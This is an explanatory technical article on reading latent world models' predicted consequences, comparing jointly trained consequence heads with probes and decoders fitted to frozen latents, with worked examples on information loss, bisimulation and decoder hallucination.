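# Reading a world model's predicted consequences: jointly trained heads versus probes on frozen latents

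## What is a consequence head, and what is a probe on frozen latents?

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will follow from the present observation and an action. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to simulate actions before taking them. Many current world models make their predictions in a compressed code, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and people cannot tell what situation the vector represents by looking at it. Researchers therefore train a second network to translate the vector into a label such as "the pan overheats", a physical quantity, or a picture.

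There are two main ways to train a model that translates a world model's latents into readable consequences. A consequence head is trained jointly with the world model, so its training signal changes the world model too. A probe is trained on frozen latents, which leaves the world model unchanged. The choice matters to anyone who relies on the translation to check a plan. Joint training may alter the predictions that the translation should reveal, while a probe can only use the information that the world model kept.

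### A pan, a camera and 192 numbers

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a cooking robot that must heat the contents of a pan without ever overheating them. Suppose the robot has a camera, and its owner has given it a picture of the goal, the same pan with its contents melted.

The part of the world model that takes in the camera image is the encoder. It turns the image into a latent, the vector in which the world model stores its estimate of the state of things. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use latents of 192 numbers. A second part, the predictor, takes the current latent and an action ("leave the pan on the plate a little longer") and computes the next latent:

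$$z_t = E_\theta(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P_\phi(z_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the image, $a_t$ is the action, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the adjustable weights of the encoder and the predictor. The hat marks a latent that the predictor computed, rather than one the encoder computed from a real image. Training reduces the squared difference between the two, $\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$. Maes and colleagues add a term that keeps the latents spread out, because the encoder could otherwise reach zero error by mapping every image to the same vector. Training uses no human labels, and the objective does not include temperature.

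Feeding the predictor its own output gives a rollout, a chain of predicted latents that runs to the end of a plan. A procedure called the planner compares rollouts. In Maes and colleagues' system, it draws a batch of random action sequences, rolls each one out, and scores it by the squared distance between the last predicted latent and the latent of the goal picture. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones close to them, and repeats. This search is called the cross-entropy method. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new picture, and plans again.

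All this works without anyone knowing what any of the 192 numbers stands for, which is convenient for training but makes the predictions hard to inspect. *LePlanner* (2026), which builds a faster planner on the same world model, describes the planning objective as a distance between "vectors no one can look at". There are also many of these vectors. By its count, a cross-entropy search with 300 candidates and 30 rounds runs the predictor about 45,000 times to produce one plan.

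The planner's score doesn't help an inspector much either, because it depends only on where the rollout ends. A plan that overheats the pan and then lets it cool can score as well as one that never overheats it, provided the last latents match. To catch the bad plan, an inspector needs a network that is applied to every latent along the way and outputs "overheats" or "does not". Such a network is a reader, meaning any network that translates a latent into a stated consequence, a physical quantity or an image. A reader that outputs an image or a full state is a decoder. The "reporter" in the AI-safety problem of eliciting latent knowledge is a more ambitious kind of reader.

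Engineers train the reader on examples instead of writing a rule because some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but very hard to express as a formula over positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives examples of such household accidents, including coffee that overflows because the robot pours too fast and dishes that fall when it pulls a mug too quickly from a cupboard. A person therefore labels frames as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns the difference from their latents. In Kim and colleagues' version, the classifier outputs one number per latent, negative for unsafe, and a plan passes if the number never drops below zero.

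### The two training problems

Write $\psi$ for the weights of the reader, $L_{\text{WM}}$ for the world model's own error and $L_{\text{read}}$ for the reader's error against the labels. A consequence head is a reader that solves its problem together with the world model:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi,\,\psi}\; L_{\text{WM}}(\theta,\phi) + w\,L_{\text{read}}(\theta,\phi,\psi)$$

The loss weight $w$ sets how much the head's error counts relative to the world model's. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a weight of one when adding a safety label to a world model's training.

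A probe is a reader of labels or quantities fitted to latents that it cannot change. Here the training has two stages. The first finds $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$ by minimising $L_{\text{WM}}$ alone, and the second keeps them fixed:

$$\min_{\psi}\; L_{\text{read}}(\theta^*,\phi^*,\psi)$$

The important difference is which parameters appear under the "min", and one gradient step shows its effect. Suppose the robot leaves the pan on the plate and the contents overheat, so the label $y$ is 1. The simplest reader uses a sigmoid to turn a weighted sum of the latent's numbers into a probability, $p = \sigma(v\cdot\hat z + b)$. Suppose it outputs $p = 0.3$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the gradient with respect to the reader's weights $v$ is $(p-y)\,\hat z = -0.7\,\hat z$, and the gradient with respect to the latent $\hat z$ is $(p-y)\,v = -0.7\,v$.

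Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so in both methods $v$ shifts a little towards $\hat z$, and the reader's output for this latent goes up. The step ends there for a probe, but training a head also changes the world model. Moving the latent in the direction $0.7\,v$ would raise the output. Backpropagation multiplies $0.7\,v$ by $w$ and converts the result into changes to the predictor's weights $\phi$ and, further back, the encoder's weights $\theta$. The world model's own error also contributes changes to these weights, which push predicted latents towards the encoded ones, and each weight moves by the sum of the two changes. The next time the robot sees this pan and considers this action, the predictor computes a somewhat different latent.

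Updating the weights also affects the planner, even though the planner itself is unchanged. It ranks plans by the distance between a predicted latent and the goal's latent, and the updated weights produce both.

The parts of the model that a head's gradient reaches depend on which latent the head reads. If it reads a predicted latent, the gradient passes through the predictor to the encoder. If it reads only the latent of a real image, the gradient reaches only the encoder, though the predictor must then adapt because its targets have shifted. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) take their encoder from a large pretrained vision network and never update it. When they experimented with backpropagating a decoder's error, the gradient could therefore change the predictor but not the encoder.

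### Where the methods come from

Both have origins in papers from the autumn of 2016, and the two papers had quite different aims.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) gave a game-playing network extra tasks so that it would learn faster when rewards are rare. One task was to predict from three recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. The extra tasks shared layers with the part of the network that chose actions, and training minimised one weighted sum of all the errors, as in the joint formula above. In a set of 3D mazes, the resulting agent averaged 87% of expert human performance, against 54% for the same agent without the additions.

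The reward predictor was "not used for anything other than shaping the features of the agent", so Jaderberg and colleagues could train it on a sample in which half the cases carried a reward, a far higher share than in the mazes. A predictor trained on such a sample will tend to overstate the chance of a reward, which is harmless as long as it serves only to shape the network. A consequence head uses the same method to shape the network, but people are also meant to believe its output.

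In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer of an image-recognition network and measured how accurately each probe identified the object in the picture. In ResNet-50, the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers and stress that the probes never influence the model. Inception v3, another network they measured, had both probes and an auxiliary branch whose error helped train the network.

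### Stop-gradient, and the matter of timing

Training a probe leaves the model unchanged because of an operation called stop-gradient. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) defines it as an operation that passes its input on unchanged in the forward pass and returns a gradient of zero in the backward pass. In PyTorch, it is called "detach". Alain and Bengio draw it as a diode, an electrical part that lets current through in only one direction.

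With a stop-gradient between latent and reader, an engineer can train both in the same run, on the same batches, and still have a reader that leaves the world model alone:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi,\,\psi}\; L_{\text{WM}}(\theta,\phi) + L_{\text{read}}\big(\psi;\ \mathrm{sg}(\hat z)\big)$$

In the pan example, the stop-gradient sets the vector $0.7\,v$ to zero, so the encoder and the predictor receive the same updates as they would without a reader.

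This still differs from fitting a reader after training has ended. A reader trained alongside the encoder has to follow latents that keep changing, so its weights at any moment partly reflect latents that the encoder no longer produces. But it gives readings during training, which is how Alain and Bengio found that a very deep network was leaving half of its layers unused. A reader fitted afterwards has a fixed target and takes less compute, because the latents can be computed once and stored. With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second when running the network each time and about 6,000 when reading saved features from disk.

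The difference in quality may be small. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) reports that a linear classifier trained alongside an image encoder, behind a stop-gradient, performed about as well as one fitted later. That result covers only classification scores on still images, though.

Recent world-model papers mostly fit their readers after training the world model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) freezes all of the world model's weights and updates only the decoder. *H-JEPA* (2026) also freezes the world model and fits its readers to detached latents. Its readers are small two-layer networks for physical quantities and a decoder for images.

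Whether a reader is a consequence head depends on whether its gradient reaches the world model, not on whether the two are trained at the same time. *H-JEPA* says its probes and decoders are trained "jointly", but this means jointly with one another. Nakamura and colleagues train their failure classifier alongside the world model in one experiment and afterwards in another, but the loss they write down has only the classifier's weights as variables.

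### A separate encoder beside the world model

An engineer can also use the consequence labels without reading the world model, by training a second encoder on those labels alone and placing it next to the unchanged world model. Mootz and colleagues build such an encoder for a ball rolling through a maze with a movable block. The planner proposes an action from the world model's latent of 192 numbers. A classifier then checks the action using a latent of 20 numbers, 16 distilled from the images and four giving the ball's position and speed.

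The second encoder takes the raw images as input, so it can keep details that the world model's encoder dropped. But no encoder can recover information that the images lack, such as the temperature of a pan when it has no visible effect in the camera image. Kim and colleagues encountered this problem with a real robot and a pan of wax.

This arrangement classifies the outcome from the observation and the proposed action, without using the world model's prediction. It may well be a better warning system. But if the world model predicts that the pan will stay cool and the second encoder's classifier outputs "overheats", the user learns something about the pan without learning why the planner rated the plan highly.

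### Three things "faithful" can mean

The word "faithful" blurs a distinction that matters in that example. Accuracy is how well a reader's output matches what happens in the world. Fidelity is how well that output matches the world model's prediction, which the planner acts on. Interference is any change that training the reader causes in the world model's predictions. A reader can do well on one of these and badly on another.

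*LePlanner* has a clear case of high fidelity with low accuracy. It fits a decoder to the finished world model and uses it to display plans for an agent that must go from one room to another through a doorway. It shows three rows of pictures: the real frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded rollout. Any difference between the first two rows comes from the decoder, and they match almost perfectly. In the third row, the agent stalls against the wall, while the real agent goes through the door. The decoded rollout therefore doesn't match what really happens, but it appears to match what the world model predicted. This evidence is limited because the second row tests the decoder only on latents from real frames, and a predicted latent may be unlike any of those. The picture of the stalled agent is useful to an inspector because it exposes a flaw in the world model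 that a reader trained to output only what really happens would have hidden.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case. In its simulations, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, stiffness and drag. One of the world models had extra training targets designed to make these hidden properties easy to read, and a linear probe on its latents recovers the drag of a gliding object almost perfectly. Yet the model predicts that objects with more drag will glide further, when in fact they stop sooner. A user who read "high drag" from the latents would reasonably conclude that the model predicts a short glide, and would be wrong about the forecast that a planner would use.

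Tan and colleagues measure the mismatch by dividing how strongly a forecast changes with a property by how strongly the true outcome changes with it. A ratio of 1 means that the forecast changes as much as the true outcome, and 0 means that it doesn't change with the property at all. In a test where the finger releases an object it has been pushing, the extra targets raised the probe's score for drag from 0.06 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect, but raised the forecast's ratio only from 0.07 to 0.12. A forecast can also be accurate when the probe does poorly. In a model without the extra targets, a linear probe recovered drag from glides much less accurately than the raw observations allow, yet the forecast glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the true rate, with a ratio of 1.04.

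These results come from a small two-dimensional simulation with models of about five million weights, and larger models may behave better. They still show that a probe's score against the true labels, the number most papers report, measures accuracy but does not establish fidelity.

Measuring interference requires comparing two world models, one trained with the reader's gradient and one without. Zhou and colleagues did this on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner succeeded in 92% of attempts when the decoder's error was not used to train the predictor, and in 80% when it was. They report a single figure for each version, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even excellent pictures from the decoder in the second version would not change the robot's lower success rate.

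A probe can't interfere with the world model, because it is trained on frozen latents. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the probe accurate, since a probe that outputs "safe" for every latent doesn't interfere either. Joint training with a head alters the world model and leaves no unaltered version to compare it with. Even if the head reports the altered model's predictions perfectly, its output doesn't show whether the model would have predicted something different, or better, without the head.

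## How does a head's training signal change what the latent state keeps?

A latent has limited capacity, and training determines what the encoder puts into it. A consequence head adds a second training signal, which may make the encoder keep a feature it would otherwise drop, or drop one it would otherwise keep. An example small enough to solve by hand shows when each happens.

### Two features and one number

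Suppose the images from the camera above the hob differ in only two features. Let $a$ be the position of the pan, and let $b$ be the colour of its contents, which darken when they burn. The features are independent of each other, and each keeps its value from one step to the next. In this example's units, $a$ has a variance of 4 and $b$ has a variance of 1. The latent is a single number, so the encoder must mix the two features or choose one:

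$$z=\sqrt{1-s}\;\frac{a}{2}+\sqrt{s}\;b$$

Dividing $a$ by 2 puts both features on the same scale. The variable $s$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the latent that goes to $b$.

The world model predicts both features at the next step. The best linear estimate from $z$ leaves an error of $4s$ on $a$ and $1-s$ on $b$, so the prediction error is $4s+(1-s)=1+3s$. The head outputs only $b$, so its error is $1-s$.

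Without a head, the error is smallest at $s=0$. The latent then holds only the pan's position, because position varies more than colour and dropping it would add more error. The remaining error of 1 is the whole variance of the colour. A probe for the colour does no better than outputting the average colour for every pan, which also gives an error of 1.

Joint training with loss weight $w$ minimises the sum

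$$(1+3s)+w(1-s)=1+w+(3-w)\,s$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so the minimum lies at one end. With $w=1$, the total is 2 if the latent holds the position and 4 if it holds the colour, so the latent keeps the position and the jointly trained head fails on the colour exactly as the probe did. With $w=5$, the totals are 6 and 4, so the latent keeps only the colour. The change comes at $w=3$, where every value of $s$ gives the same total. Above 3, the head's error drops to 0 and the prediction error rises from 1 to 4. The user gets perfect reports of burnt food, but the world model no longer represents where the pan is, so a probe for the position would fail.

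For other variances, the head changes the latent only if $w>\sigma_a^2/\sigma_b^2-1$. If the position had a variance of 100, the weight would have to exceed 99. The effect of a loss weight therefore depends on the variances, and the weight of one that Mootz and colleagues used could have a large effect in one model and a negligible effect in another. A danger that appears as a few grey pixels of smoke adds very little to the error of a model that predicts images, so a head that predicts the danger may need a very high weight.

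### When the latent has room for both

If the latent has two numbers, one can hold the position and the other the colour. Both errors are then zero at any loss weight, so the two objectives no longer conflict. The head also has no advantage over a probe, because the world model keeps the colour even at $w=0$ and a probe can read it perfectly. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proves a similar result for linear models that share a layer between tasks. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are tasks, the model can solve each task separately, with no transfer between them, while a layer that is too small can make the tasks interfere.

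Counting dimensions is only a rough measure of capacity. A single real number could in principle hold both features, for instance by alternating their digits, so theorists measure capacity in bits. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proves a general limit of this kind:

$$\sum_{t} I(Z;Y_t)\;\le\; C+\mathrm{TC}$$

$I(Z;Y_t)$ is the information that the latent $Z$ carries about target $Y_t$, $C$ is the latent's capacity, and TC, the total correlation, measures how much the targets overlap. Suppose a one-bit latent is used to predict two yes-or-no labels, each "yes" half the time. If the labels are independent, the latent can carry at most one bit about the pair, so a latent that fully determines one label carries no information about the other. If the labels always agree, the same bit determines both. A head therefore uses little of the latent's capacity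 when its label overlaps with information the predictor already needs.

Even if a latent of 192 numbers has room for a pan and its contents, the encoder will use that room for the right features only if something in the training makes it do so. The world model in the example had to predict the features themselves, much as a model that predicts images does, whereas Maes and colleagues' model only has to predict its own latents. Under that objective, because both features persist, the next latent equals the present one whatever the value of $s$, and the latent prediction error is zero for every mixture. Any head with a positive weight, however small, would then make the encoder use the whole one-number latent for the colour. A larger latent needn't keep both features either, because other predictable details, such as the brightness of the kitchen, can fill it. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in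 Latent World Models* (2026) shows formally that two distinct physical outcomes can share one exactly predictable latent, so the prediction error can be low even when the encoder has merged them.

Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained Maes and colleagues' design on a simple game with two balls. A white ball moves and bounces on its own, and a red ball moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one, so it needs both positions. Across pairs of images, they measured how well the difference in each ball's position correlated with the distance between the latents. The correlation was 0.42 for the white ball and −0.01 for the red one, although the latent had 128 numbers.

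They then added a head that learns the positions and sizes of both balls, with a loss weight of 0.1. The correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43, the one for the white ball fell to 0.33, and planning improved. A small weight was enough to make the latent state keep the red ball, as one would expect when latent prediction alone doesn't reward keeping it. The white ball's correlation fell only partway, unlike the abrupt switch in the linear example. These correlations test whether a position affects the distances between latents, which the planner uses, so a probe might still recover a position that barely affects them.

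The head's depth matters too. Zhu and colleagues kept theirs to two layers because slightly deeper heads brought the problem back. A plausible reason is that a deeper head can extract the positions from a poorly organised latent, which leaves less error to drive changes in the encoder.

### Which differences must survive

The colour of a pan's contents is visible in the present image, but many consequences appear only after several actions. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what a jointly trained latent must keep in such cases. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts latents instead of pixels, as Maes and colleagues' model does. Yu and colleagues jointly train an encoder, a predictor and a head that reads the encoded latent, with no loss term that keeps the latents spread out.

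The theorem uses an equivalence called bisimulation. Two observations are equivalent if their labels match now and would still match after any sequence of actions applied to both. Two pans that differ only in handle colour are equivalent for the label "overheated". A cold pan and a hot pan may both have the label "not overheated", but they are not equivalent if another minute on the plate would overheat only the hot one.

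To find all the equivalent pairs of states, Yu and colleagues list the pairs that are not equivalent. They start with every pair whose labels differ, then repeatedly add any pair that some action turns into a pair already on the list, until no more can be added. The pairs that never reach the list form the largest bisimulation, which merges all the states that the labels and dynamics allow. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *DeepMDP* that a smaller relation, in which each state is equivalent only to itself, also satisfies the definition.

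The theorem has two conditions. The environment must be deterministic, so that an observation $o$ and an action $a$ always lead to the same next observation $f(o,a)$. Both losses must also be exactly zero. If $R_\psi$ is the head and $y(o)$ is the true label, this means that for every observation and action

$$P_\phi(E_\theta(o),a)=E_\theta(f(o,a)),\qquad R_\psi(E_\theta(o))=y(o)$$

Under these conditions, two observations that are not equivalent always have different latents.

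To prove this, suppose two observations have the same latent. The head gives the same output for both, and since it makes no errors, their labels must be equal. For any action, the predictor also computes the same next latent for both, and since it makes no errors either, the two next observations have equal latents. Repeating the argument shows that the labels agree after every sequence of actions, so the two observations are equivalent. Observations that are not equivalent must therefore have different latents.

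The conditions also make the head right about plans. If it reads a predicted latent, then

$$R_\psi(P_\phi(E_\theta(o),a))=R_\psi(E_\theta(f(o,a)))=y(f(o,a))$$

The head's output, the world model's prediction and the real outcome all agree, so accuracy and fidelity coincide. They can differ only when at least one of the conditions fails.

The guarantee prevents the encoder from merging observations that are not equivalent, but it doesn't make the encoder merge equivalent ones, so the latent may still contain the colour of the handle. To address this, *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains the encoder on a bisimulation objective together with the predictor, so that the encoder discards visual details that don't matter for control. Its latents are a tenth of the size of those in Zhou and colleagues' DINO-WM.

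The theorem also does not guarantee how far apart two latents are. A difference in the tenth decimal place would satisfy the theorem but hardly affect a planner that compares distances.

Yu and colleagues also prove a version for finite datasets, which protects fewer pairs of observations. A pair is protected only if the dataset shows that the two observations differ, either in their labels or in what follows when the same action is taken from both. If no recording shows what happens when the hot pan stays on the plate, the encoder may give the hot and cold pans the same latent even when both training losses are zero. More data can only add to the protected pairs. This limitation is serious for a safety check because engineers have good reasons not to record many accidents.

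### Nine clusters from a label with two values

Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on small images of zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object. The objects keep their shape and colour throughout an episode, but their positions change at random at every step. The head learns a reward that is 1 when there are exactly four objects and 0 otherwise.

Such a head should separate the latents into nine groups, one for each number of objects, even though the reward has only two values. Three objects and five objects both have a reward of 0, but adding one object gives four and six, which have different rewards. Zero and one become distinguishable after three additions, which give three and four. Every other pair can also be distinguished by some sequence of actions.

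The latents of 256 images formed nine clusters. Yu and colleagues trained a decoder on these latents behind a stop-gradient, but it could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position. The encoder apparently kept the number of objects and dropped nearly everything else.

Neither loss achieved this alone. With only the reward loss, the latents formed three rough groups, for zero to two, three to five and six to eight objects. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because that run needed a much lower learning rate to converge. With only the dynamics loss, Yu and colleagues report, without a plot, that all the latents collapsed into a single compact cluster.

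A probe on a collapsed latent would have nothing to read, but few engineers would use such a model, so the head is usually less necessary than the collapse suggests. Maes and colleagues prevent the collapse by keeping the latents spread out. Another common method puts a stop-gradient on the latent that the predictor is trained to match, so that training can't reduce the error by moving the target. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, prove that this avoids collapse in a linear model. In their experiments with simulated robots, removing the stop-gradient made latents of 50 numbers lose many of their independent dimensions. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the predictor must also stay close to its optimum, and that adding noise to it causes collapse. None of these methods uses a consequence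 label, but they only keep latents from becoming identical. The red ball shows that a well-spread latent can still omit something the planner needs.

Another run gives the clearest evidence that the label determines what the latent keeps. Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with 256 numbers computed from the image by a fixed random formula. Almost every pair of images then had different labels, so by the theorem almost every pair had to have different latents. The latents were no longer organised by count, and the decoder could now recover the objects' positions and part of their shape and colour. Training a head on a narrow label can therefore leave too little information in the latent to fit a probe for something else later.

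The encoder sometimes spread the clusters into large blobs during training, which the one-sided theorem allows, and Yu and colleagues plotted the clusters when they were most compact. They had also chosen a 69-layer encoder to encourage merging. The experiment shows that joint training can produce a very selective latent, but a different encoder might retain more.

### When the losses stay above zero

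Real training never brings both losses to exactly zero. This may not matter much for a label that describes the present. If the head's output is always less than 0.5 away from the true label (0 or 1), observations with different labels still can't share a latent. But engineers usually monitor the average error, which can be low even when the head misses every rare event. If the pan is overheated in one frame out of a thousand, a head that always outputs "safe" has an average squared error of only 0.001.

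Consequences that lie further ahead are harder to protect, because errors in the predictor add up. Gelada and colleagues analyse this with a graded version of bisimulation. Instead of sorting pairs into equivalent and not equivalent, it gives each pair a distance $\tilde d$, based on how much their rewards differ now and later. Each step of delay multiplies a difference by a discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1. For a model trained to predict rewards and next latents, they prove that

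$$\tilde d(o_1,o_2)\;\le\; K\,\|z_1-z_2\|+2\left(L_R+\frac{\gamma K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\,L_P\right)$$

$L_R$ and $L_P$ are the largest errors that the reward head and the predictor make anywhere. $K_R$ and $K_P$ limit how sharply the outputs of the head and the predictor can change with the latent, and the constant $K$ depends on these limits and on $\gamma$. If two observations have the same latent, the first term is zero, but the second remains. If $L_R$ and $L_P$ are also zero, the second term is zero too, which agrees with the theorem above.

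Small errors can leave a large gap. With $\gamma=0.9$, $K_R=K_P=1$ and maximum errors of 0.01, the second term is 0.2, on a scale where two observations whose rewards always differ by 1 are at a distance of 1. So the bound doesn't rule out the model giving the same latent to two observations whose rewards agree now and for the next 15 steps and differ by 1 from then on. In the kitchen, these could be a pan that will be fine and a pan that will burn after a delay.

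The largest error over all possible states is also impossible to measure in practice. Gelada and colleagues therefore prove a related bound, on differences in expected future reward, that uses average errors. For each state, the bound divides the average error by the fraction of visits that go to that state, so a state that makes up a thousandth of all visits has the error multiplied by a thousand. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare situations, such as most accidents.

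*What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (2026) calculates the gap for trained models of vehicle motion. When prediction error is above zero, the paper's guarantee separates latents only above a certain scale. In the models it examined, that scale was 3.3 to 6.0 times the typical distance between neighbouring latents, so the guarantee does not cover fine distinctions.

Joint training can also make low losses harder to reach. In an artificial environment, Gelada and colleagues found that training spent a long time in poor local solutions before it found a good representation. They attribute this to competition between the reward loss and the transition loss. Someone who stopped such a run early might blame the loss weight or the size of the latent when the run only needed more training.

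### When the environment is random

In a random environment, the same observation and action can lead to different outcomes. The definition of bisimulation can handle this: two states are equivalent if they have the same rewards and the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. The usual training loss is more of a problem. For a predictor that outputs a single latent, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

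$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z'-z'\|^2=\|\hat z'-\mathbb{E}[z']\|^2+\mathrm{Var}(z')$$

The expected squared error in predicting the next latent $z'$ is the sum of the predictor's squared distance from the average next latent $\mathbb{E}[z']$ and the variance of $z'$ around that average. Only the encoder can reduce the variance, by dropping whatever is unpredictable. Ni and colleagues prove that the squared error matches the ideal measure in a deterministic environment but is only an upper bound on it in a random one. A stop-gradient on the target latent helps because it keeps the error from changing the encoder through the target.

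The count in the counting experiment is deterministic, but the images already contain this kind of randomness, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The objects' positions change at random, and any trace of them in the latent makes the next latent harder to predict, which probably explains why the decoder could not recover the positions. Shape and colour are mostly predictable, but an image with no objects is completely dark, so it doesn't show which shape and colour will appear next. When the random formula replaced the reward, the head's signal was evidently strong enough to keep the positions in the latent anyway.

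Even a predictor that exactly matches the average of the possible future latents can cause a reader to give wrong outputs. Suppose a faulty thermostat burns the food half the time. The average of the "burnt" and "fine" latents may resemble neither, and a head trained only on latents of real images has not been trained on such an input. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) replaces the single prediction with a distribution over future latents. An engineer could draw many samples from such a distribution, run a reader on each, and count how often it outputs "burnt".

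*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) gives the clearest example of how randomness affects what the encoder keeps. Its images are 12 by 12 pixels, and a small patch in one corner switches at random at every step. The agent can't influence the patch, but the right action depends on it. When the encoder was trained only on latent prediction, a linear probe recovered the patch's state 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Enlarging the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the probe's accuracy only to 56%.

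Pendharkar then added a reward signal to the training, and the probe's accuracy rose to 100% for latents of up to 512 numbers. The encoder still dropped patches that had no effect on the reward. The probe reached 77% with rewards for only 2% of the training steps, and 100% with rewards for 5%. The images were tiny and artificial, and Pendharkar makes no claim about how often large models lose such features. Even when the latent keeps the patch, a reader can report its present state but cannot forecast the next coin flip.

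## What can a probe or decoder on frozen latents show, and where does it mislead?

Training a probe or decoder on a frozen world model's latents changes neither the model's predictions nor the planner's choices, so an engineer can train a new one for each new question and discard it afterwards.

That doesn't make the reader faithful, because its output depends on its own weights as well as the latent. Those weights depend on the examples and loss used to train it, which may have little to do with the predictions a planner compares. Some of the resulting errors, such as a blurred picture, are easy to spot, but others look exactly like a good reading.

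### Current practice

A world model that predicts latents does not output images, so researchers usually add a decoder after training. *H-JEPA* stacks several world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. Each level has its own probes and decoder, trained on the latents of recorded frames. The decoders then turn the latents predicted along the planned path into images.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that first picks intermediate goals in latent space and then searches for actions to reach them. To show the goals for a robot arm, the researchers trained a 12-block transformer decoder for 100 epochs on frozen features of real robot videos. For mazes, they fitted a much smaller network that outputs only the agent's two coordinates. The smaller network shows less, but it has far fewer ways to add details that aren't in the latents.

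The decoder's training loss also affects how it draws details that the latent leaves open. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a video model with a version that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, has a decoder trained on squared pixel error. Averaging the possibilities gives the lowest squared error, so an open detail comes out blurred. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses a diffusion decoder, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps guided by the latent. Such a decoder tends to draw one possibility sharply, even though the latent doesn't specify it. Decoding the same latent several times helps to expose this, because the latent doesn't determine a detail that changes between pictures. A detail that stays the same may be in the latent, or the decoder may add it every time.

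*RoboJEPA* also gets more information from a decoder by keeping it and the encoder fixed and changing only the size of the predictor. Decoded rollouts from small predictors blur the moment when the gripper touches an object, while those from large predictors show the contact and the folding of soft objects. The difference must start in the predictor, but part of it could still arise in the decoder if large predictors produce latents more like the encoded ones the decoder was trained on.

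### Details missing from the latent

Suppose the encoder has dropped the colour $c$ of the pan's contents. A reader $R$ receives only the latent $z$, so it can't carry more information about the colour than $z$ does:

$$I(c;R(z))\le I(c;z)$$

A probe or decoder, however large, cannot recover information that the latent lacks (the data-processing inequality). If the latent carries no information about burning, and one frame in a thousand shows burnt food, the best possible probe gives every pan a 0.001 probability of burnt food, which an inspector would take to mean "safe".

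In one of the mazes used for *H-JEPA*, a blue dot wanders and jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. Probes recover its position less accurately at higher levels, and it fades from the decoded pictures while the red agent remains visible. Losing the dot doesn't harm the task, since the dot never affects the agent. But if the dot stood for a person walking through a room, the decoded picture would omit that person.

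Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, describe a more damaging case. In a simulation of a robot arm moving a cube, they replaced the distant background with a random photograph that stayed fixed within each episode. They left the robot, cube and physics unchanged. The latents of Maes and colleagues' model then clustered by photograph, and planning success fell from 74% to 52%. A decoder scored on pixel error could still do well with such latents by reproducing the photograph.

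A probe could do well there too, because it can scale up a difference that barely affects the planner. Suppose moving the cube from one side of the table to the other changes a single number in the latent by 0.01. A linear probe can multiply that number by 100 and recover the position accurately, but the planner's squared distance changes by only 0.0001.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the latent lacks the information either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) passed the true state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information. A linear probe recovered the state poorly from the output, while a nonlinear probe recovered it perfectly.

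A more direct test is to change the detail and check whether the input to the probe or decoder changes. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this idea to networks that sharpen low-resolution images. In one example, making the buildings in a picture look dilapidated leaves the low-resolution version practically the same, so no decoder can determine their condition from it. In another, a group of houses clearly changes the low-resolution version, so any decoder consistent with its input must draw something similar. With a world model, an engineer could photograph the same pan with burnt and unburnt contents and compare the two latents. If they are equal, any colour the decoded picture shows for the contents comes from the decoder.

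### Details supplied by the decoder

*AdaJEPA* (2026) trained its decoder on pictures of a blue agent pushing blocks of four shapes. Given a smaller T-shaped block that was not in its training data, the decoder drew the closest shapes that were. It also tended to restore the original colours when the researchers changed them, for instance by making the agent red. A viewer could easily conclude that the world model had got the shape or colour wrong, when the decoder had simply not been trained to draw the new one.

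*Do You Remember?* (2026) shows how convincing this can be. The researchers trained a diffusion decoder to reconstruct faces from the internal states of a language model that also processes images. The pictures were blurred but had a facial outline, a neck and roughly the right skin tone, so the internal states seemed to preserve the structure of the face. A controlled experiment later showed that this structure came from what the decoder had learned about faces in general. The system isn't a world model, but the same thing could happen with any decoder trained on a narrow set of scenes. For example, a decoder trained on kitchens could draw a plausible hob whether or not the latent contains one.

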